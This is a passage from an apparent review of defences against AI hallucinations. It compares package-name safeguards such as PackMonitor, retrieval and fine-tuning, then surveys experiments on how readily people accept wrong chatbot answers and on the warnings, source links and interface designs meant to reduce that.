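Both methods are vulnerable because the attacker writes much of the record they examine. In Raj and Sahu's classifier, the number of maintainers and the presence of a GitHub link supply 82% of the signal, and an attacker can fake both. The packages in the August campaign already came with about 80 kilobytes of plausible-looking filler code. Metadata checks help decide which packages a person should review, but a clean result is weak evidence of safety.

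*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) prevents a model from writing a package name that isn't on a list of 706,618 PyPI names. A model selects each piece of text according to a set of probabilities. When it starts to write a package name after the Python command "pip install", PackMonitor gives zero probability to every piece that can't lead to a listed name. It also prevents the name from ending until it matches a full entry.

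Liu and colleagues tested this on five small open models, with 1,000 rounds of coding requests for each. They compared it with RAG, which here meant adding valid package names to the prompt, and with asking the model to review its own answer. The table gives the share of recommended packages that did not exist:

| Model | No mitigation | RAG | Self-review | PackMonitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
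| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 8.39% | 5.77% | 7.55% | 0% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 6.27% | 5.94% | 3.98% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 3.25% | 3.33% | 1.95% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.93% | 4.79% | 3.93% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.71% | 5.15% | 4.22% | 0% |

PackMonitor increased response time by 7% to 24% on four of the models and by 28% on Llama 3. It did not change the models' scores on a standard coding test.

The zeros follow from the design, since the model cannot write a name that isn't on the list. The protection therefore depends on what the list contains, and a list refreshed nightly from PyPI will soon include any package that an attacker has registered. A model that can't write an invented name may also write a real but wrong one, such as tabula. Liu and colleagues covered only "pip install" commands in chat answers, not the configuration files in which larger projects usually list their packages.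 The method also needs access to the model's probabilities, which customers of a closed commercial model normally don't have.

A short list of packages that an organisation has reviewed would fix the first of these problems, and Liu and colleagues note that PackMonitor can use one. OWASP's advice on secure coding practices is most useful here. A rule that developers and agents may install only reviewed packages works whether an unwanted name came from a model, a typing error or a colleague. The organisation can enforce this rule at installation, without PackMonitor. The drawback is that somebody has to review each new package, and none of these studies measured how much time that takes or how often developers get around the rule.

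Blocking package installation scripts, another common precaution, would not have stopped the August campaign, because its code ran when a program loaded the package.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

OWASP lists RAG first among its mitigations, but in Liu and colleagues' test it substantially reduced invented packages for only one of the five models. The rate for Qwen2.5-Coder barely changed, at 20 invented packages out of 600 compared with 18 out of 553. They suggest that the added information may make a model overconfident, though they did not test this. Including a list of valid names in the prompt does not force the model to use one of them.

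Web search, a form of retrieval, made a far larger difference in the study by Spira and colleagues, which examined 1,381 clone commands from the coding agent Cursor CLI. The commands were correct 93.4% of the time when the agent had searched first and 0.9% of the time when it hadn't. The agent chose when to search, so this was not a controlled comparison, but the gap is too wide for that choice to explain most of it. The models could not have known the owners of very new projects, and search results usually identified them.

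The agent skipped the search in 32% of cases, and small changes in wording affected how often it searched. For one project, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never searched when the user wrote "clone" and the project's name, but searched 80% of the time when the user asked it to print the command. A Gemini model did nearly the opposite. A deployer that relies on retrieval should therefore make the search compulsory. Even then, search failed about half the time on a project whose name matched other projects.

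Retrieval also has limits when the answer is a paragraph rather than a name. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) tested commercial legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering, and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of responses, depending on the tool. Those products have since changed, so the figures are a poor guide to current versions. But a model can still retrieve a real case and misstate what the court decided, and a registry lookup would not catch that error.

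### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can reduce the number of package names that models invent. Spracklen and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Coder and CodeLlama further on examples without hallucinated packages. When Liu and colleagues tested the resulting models, DeepSeek-Coder's rate of invented packages had fallen from 16.14% to 2.66% and CodeLlama's from 26.28% to 10.27%. The starting rates are higher than those in the table because the questions were different.

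But the same training made the models worse at programming. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, CodeLlama's share of correct solutions fell from 18.3% to 4.3%. DeepSeek-Coder's fell from 72.6% to 45.7%, so it wrote about twice as many wrong programs as before. Liu and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned models often failed to follow formatting instructions.

Both models are small and date from 2023, so a better training method or a stronger model might avoid most of this damage. Deployers who fine-tune a model to reduce one type of error should still test it on its ordinary tasks, because they may otherwise miss a drop in performance there. Fine-tuning also suits package names poorly because registries change every day, and the training examples can't include names that attackers register later.

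## Experiments on people: overreliance and the mitigations aimed at users

Some false output will get past any technical mitigation, and its effect then depends on the reader. Four of OWASP's eight measures are meant to make readers more careful: human oversight and cross-checking, risk communication, interface design, and training. Researchers test such measures by showing people a mix of right and wrong AI answers and recording which ones they accept.

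### Two measures of reliance

The overreliance rate is the share of wrong AI answers that people accept, and the underreliance rate is the share of right answers that they reject. An experiment needs to measure both, because a warning that made people reject every answer would reduce overreliance to zero but make the AI useless.

Take an invented example. An assistant is right 90% of the time, and a person who rejects its answer gets the question right 70% of the time. Without a warning, people accept 60% of the wrong answers and 95% of the right ones. With a warning, they accept 40% and 85%. Over 1,000 questions, the warning has two effects:

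- Of the 100 wrong answers, people reject 20 more than before, and they get 14 of those questions right.
- Of the 900 right answers, people reject 90 more than before, and they get 27 of those questions wrong.

The warning cuts overreliance by a third, but final accuracy falls from 91.5% to 90.2%. The same warning would raise accuracy if the assistant were right less than about 82% of the time. If the assistant were wrong half the time, as in several of the experiments below, the warning would raise accuracy by 5.5 percentage points. A measure that improves accuracy in such an experiment may therefore reduce it when a company adds the measure to a more accurate assistant.

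Accuracy also counts every error equally. If accepting a wrong answer installs malware and rejecting a right one wastes a minute, the warning may be worth having anyway.

### How readily people accept wrong answers

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting AI output with minimal scrutiny. In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. Of the participants, 121 worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to about half of the questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest.

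People who consulted the chatbot accepted 79.8% of its wrong answers and rejected 7.3% of its right ones. The first figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same tempting wrong answer without it. A better comparison is with the group that had no chatbot, which got 45.8% of the questions right. The group with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was not. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 points and right advice raised it by about 25, so access to a chatbot that was wrong half the time still helped slightly on average. These figures include the nearly half of questions on which people never consulted the chatbot, so its effect when they did was probably larger.

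People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77% against 65%), and their confidence did not fall significantly when they received more wrong advice.

Doctors are vulnerable to overreliance too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 participants had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors received error-free recommendations, and the other half received ones with deliberate errors in three of the cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of each group consulted the recommendations.

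The doctors with flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those with correct advice on all six cases, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The researchers attribute this to automation bias, but their design can't fully support that, because even a doctor who rejected every planted error would have lacked correct advice that the comparison group had. A third group without AI would have helped show how much of the difference came from following wrong advice rather than from lacking correct advice.

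People accept wrong answers partly because they can barely tell them apart from right ones. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be correct. They compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. When a right answer and a wrong answer are picked at random, the model's confidence is higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. For people reading the model's ordinary explanations, the figure was 59% to 60%, and guessing would give 50%. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

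The evidence on programmers is thinner. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, yet were more likely to believe their code was secure. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that 44.5% of surveyed practitioners mostly or completely trusted unmodified AI-generated code. One interviewee admitted to sometimes pushing such code without adequate review. These answers describe attitudes and habits and can't be converted into an overreliance rate.

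### Human oversight

A reviewer with relevant expertise catches many errors but also introduces some. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a retrieval-based assistant that cites its sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

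When a physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician switched to the wrong answer 35% of the time. Physicians who thought at least one citation supported the wrong answer switched in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 for those who saw no such support. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign supportive citations, so physicians who were already inclined to believe CORA may have been quicker to see support. Still, the result suggests a weakness in combining retrieval with human review, because a source that seems to confirm a false answer can persuade the reviewer to accept it.

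A human reviewer does not always improve on the AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials in which doctors with an AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. One of them, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), tested 70 clinicians, with the AI giving either the first or the second opinion. Both approaches worked better than conventional resources. These trials may undervalue doctors, though, because a written case already contains the facts that a doctor would normally have to get by questioning and examining a patient.

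Oversight also takes time. In one trial in *AI Consilium*, doctors using GPT-4 managed patients better but took longer than doctors without it.

### Cross-checking and source links

The simplest way to encourage users to check an answer is to put source links beside it. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, and a prepared response from an imaginary model called Theta. Half of the responses were wrong. Some came with an explanation, some with three source links, some with both and some with neither:

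| Response format | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 78.2% | 32.8% |
| With explanation | 82.8% | 21.8% |
| With source links | 68.2% | 26.6% |
| With both | 76.9% | 20.1% |

Source links reduced both kinds of error, which few measures in this section did. Explanations made people accept more right and wrong answers. Since chatbots normally explain their answers, the most relevant comparison for a deployer is between the second and fourth rows, where adding links lowered acceptance of wrong answers by about six points. Acceptance rates are high partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong on their own.

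The links added about 30 seconds per question when the AI's answer was wrong and 11 seconds when it was right. Most participants (189 of the 308) never clicked a link. When the AI was wrong, people answered 37.0% of questions correctly when they clicked and 24.2% when they didn't. People chose whether to click, so more careful participants may account for some of this difference. Even when they clicked, people accepted 63% of the wrong answers, although the linked pages were real, relevant and generally accurate.

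*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American AI users, most of whom said they check AI answers at least some of the time. They may still check rarely, and a survey can't show whether their checks catch errors.

People are also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicts itself. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, one wrong response stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with inconsistent explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. A deployer could try to flag such contradictions automatically, but this check would miss false answers that are internally consistent.

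### Warnings

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports the most direct test of risk communication. 400 online participants answered two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. They gave an initial answer, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The advice on the logic questions was wrong half the time.

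One group saw the plain advice. A second group also saw a reminder to verify it. For a third, coloured highlighting marked the words about which the model was less certain. A fourth saw an argument for the answer but had to work out the answer itself. These are the results for the logic questions, counting only cases where the participant's first answer differed from the advice:

| Version of the advice | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected |
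| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 56% | 34% |
| Reminder to verify | 44% | 29% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| Answer left implicit | 37% | 42% |

The reminder was the only version that significantly improved the balance between accepting right and wrong advice, and it added little reading time. But the evidence is weak. Neither of the reminder's two effects was statistically significant separately, and neither participants' final accuracy nor the balance on the jar questions improved significantly. The researchers had also asked participants not to consult outside sources, so they could not follow the reminder, which could only make them think again.

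Bo and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a similar reminder reduced students' overreliance in a real classroom. They also caution that users may learn to ignore a permanent warning. An experiment with four questions is too short to detect this, but most deployers show the same warning under every answer for months.

### Expressed uncertainty

A warning that appears only when the model is unsure should in theory be better than a permanent one, but the results depend on how the interface presents the uncertainty. Bo and colleagues' highlighting lowered acceptance of wrong advice by 18 points. It also seemed to raise rejection of right advice by 14 points, though this change was not significant. If both effects are real, highlighting would reduce accuracy wherever right advice outnumbered wrong advice by more than about 1.3 to 1 in these disagreements. Highlighting also made participants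 rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful.

Highlighting had the opposite effect in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), which gave 192 people eight medical questions with AI answers, four right and four wrong. Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often, perhaps because the unmarked words then looked certain. Showing the uncertainty of each reasoning step led people to do fewer web searches and open fewer of the supplied links, so it partly replaced the checking it was meant to support. None of the formats reliably improved accuracy.

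The wording of uncertainty also matters. Villavicencio and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, while "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at judging answers when the wording matched the model's confidence, but their own final answers were no more accurate. They estimated this by selecting suitable responses after the experiment, not by testing a live system that adjusts its wording.

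Percentages are also easy to misread. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users, some took a confidence score as the chance that the answer was correct, and others as the proportion of it that was correct. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so they didn't need to. The researchers then tested confidence and source indicators on 5,151 people and found small effects on trust and perceived accuracy, which disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. This matters little in practice, because users seldom find out. A bigger limitation is that the researchers measured perceptions, which may not predict what people do.

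Better interface design cannot fix a poor confidence signal. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a model that must discard more than half of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding its least confident answers. Low confidence only partly predicts error, so an interface that accurately shows uncertainty will also cast doubt on many correct answers.

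### Forced pauses

An interface can also make people think before they accept an answer. Bo and colleagues' fourth version, which left the answer implicit, reduced acceptance of wrong advice on the logic questions from 56% to 37%. On the jar questions, participants had to finish the calculation themselves. If any movement toward the AI's number counts as acceptance, they accepted 57% of the bad advice instead of 85%, but rejected 33% of the good advice instead of 9%. They also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they took for their first answer, and some apparently decided that the advice was not worth the effort of calculating.

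Another option is to withhold the AI's answer until users have formed their own. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics (DBMI), describes research in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) also found physicians more susceptible to wrong suggestions that came early, though they rarely switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong one.

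Answering first is only a partial safeguard. All of Bo and colleagues' participants did so, and those who saw the plain advice still accepted more than half of the wrong advice that contradicted their answers. It also requires people to do the whole task themselves before the AI can help. That may be acceptable for a diagnosis, but few companies would want it for routine emails.

### Training

The trial in Pakistan shows that doctors could still be misled by wrong advice after 20 hours of training. It cannot show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it.

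Shaw and Nave's third experiment offers better evidence that people can learn to be more careful. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, half of the 450 participants received a 20-cent bonus and immediate notice of whether their answer was right. The share of wrong advice that people rejected rose from 20% to 42%, so they still accepted most of it. The experiment can't separate the effects of the money and the feedback. Few jobs provide such immediate feedback, but a company could imitate it by planting known errors in training exercises and telling staff which ones they missed.

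Neither experiment tested whether trained people remain careful months later in their normal work. Training might also make people too suspicious, and a deployer would notice this only by measuring how often trained people reject correct output.

### From the laboratory to the workplace

Participants in these experiments usually had little reason to care about the result. Bo and colleagues paid participants $1.28 plus a bonus of up to 26 cents, and the median participant finished in under ten minutes. A lawyer with a filing or a doctor with a patient has more to lose from an error, but is also busier and may have used the same tool successfully hundreds of times, so overreliance could be higher or lower in practice. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, even the randomised trials with doctors have mostly used fixed written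 cases or structured tasks.

The error rate matters even more, because in many experiments the researchers choose it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study of 27 radiologists who read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI (not a language model). The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced.

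By contrast, the pathologists in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) used a real model, again not a language model, that made its own mistakes. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%), and the researchers recorded harm from adopting a wrong prediction in 12 readings (0.2% of the total). The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but total harm depends on how often the AI is wrong as well as how readily people believe it. Rare errors could also be harder to catch, since people may stop looking for them.

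Most of the language-model experiments used GPT-4o or older models. Newer models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, so a measure that makes users more suspicious is now less likely to keep them from accepting a wrong answer and more likely to make them reject a correct one.

Direct evidence from real work is scarce. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, some doctors received help from a chatbot called PreA before consultations. An automated classifier could not reliably distinguish their clinical notes from those of doctors without it. The researchers call this compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's output. The result suggests that doctors did not copy the output wholesale, but a doctor can accept one wrong statement without changing the general character of the notes.
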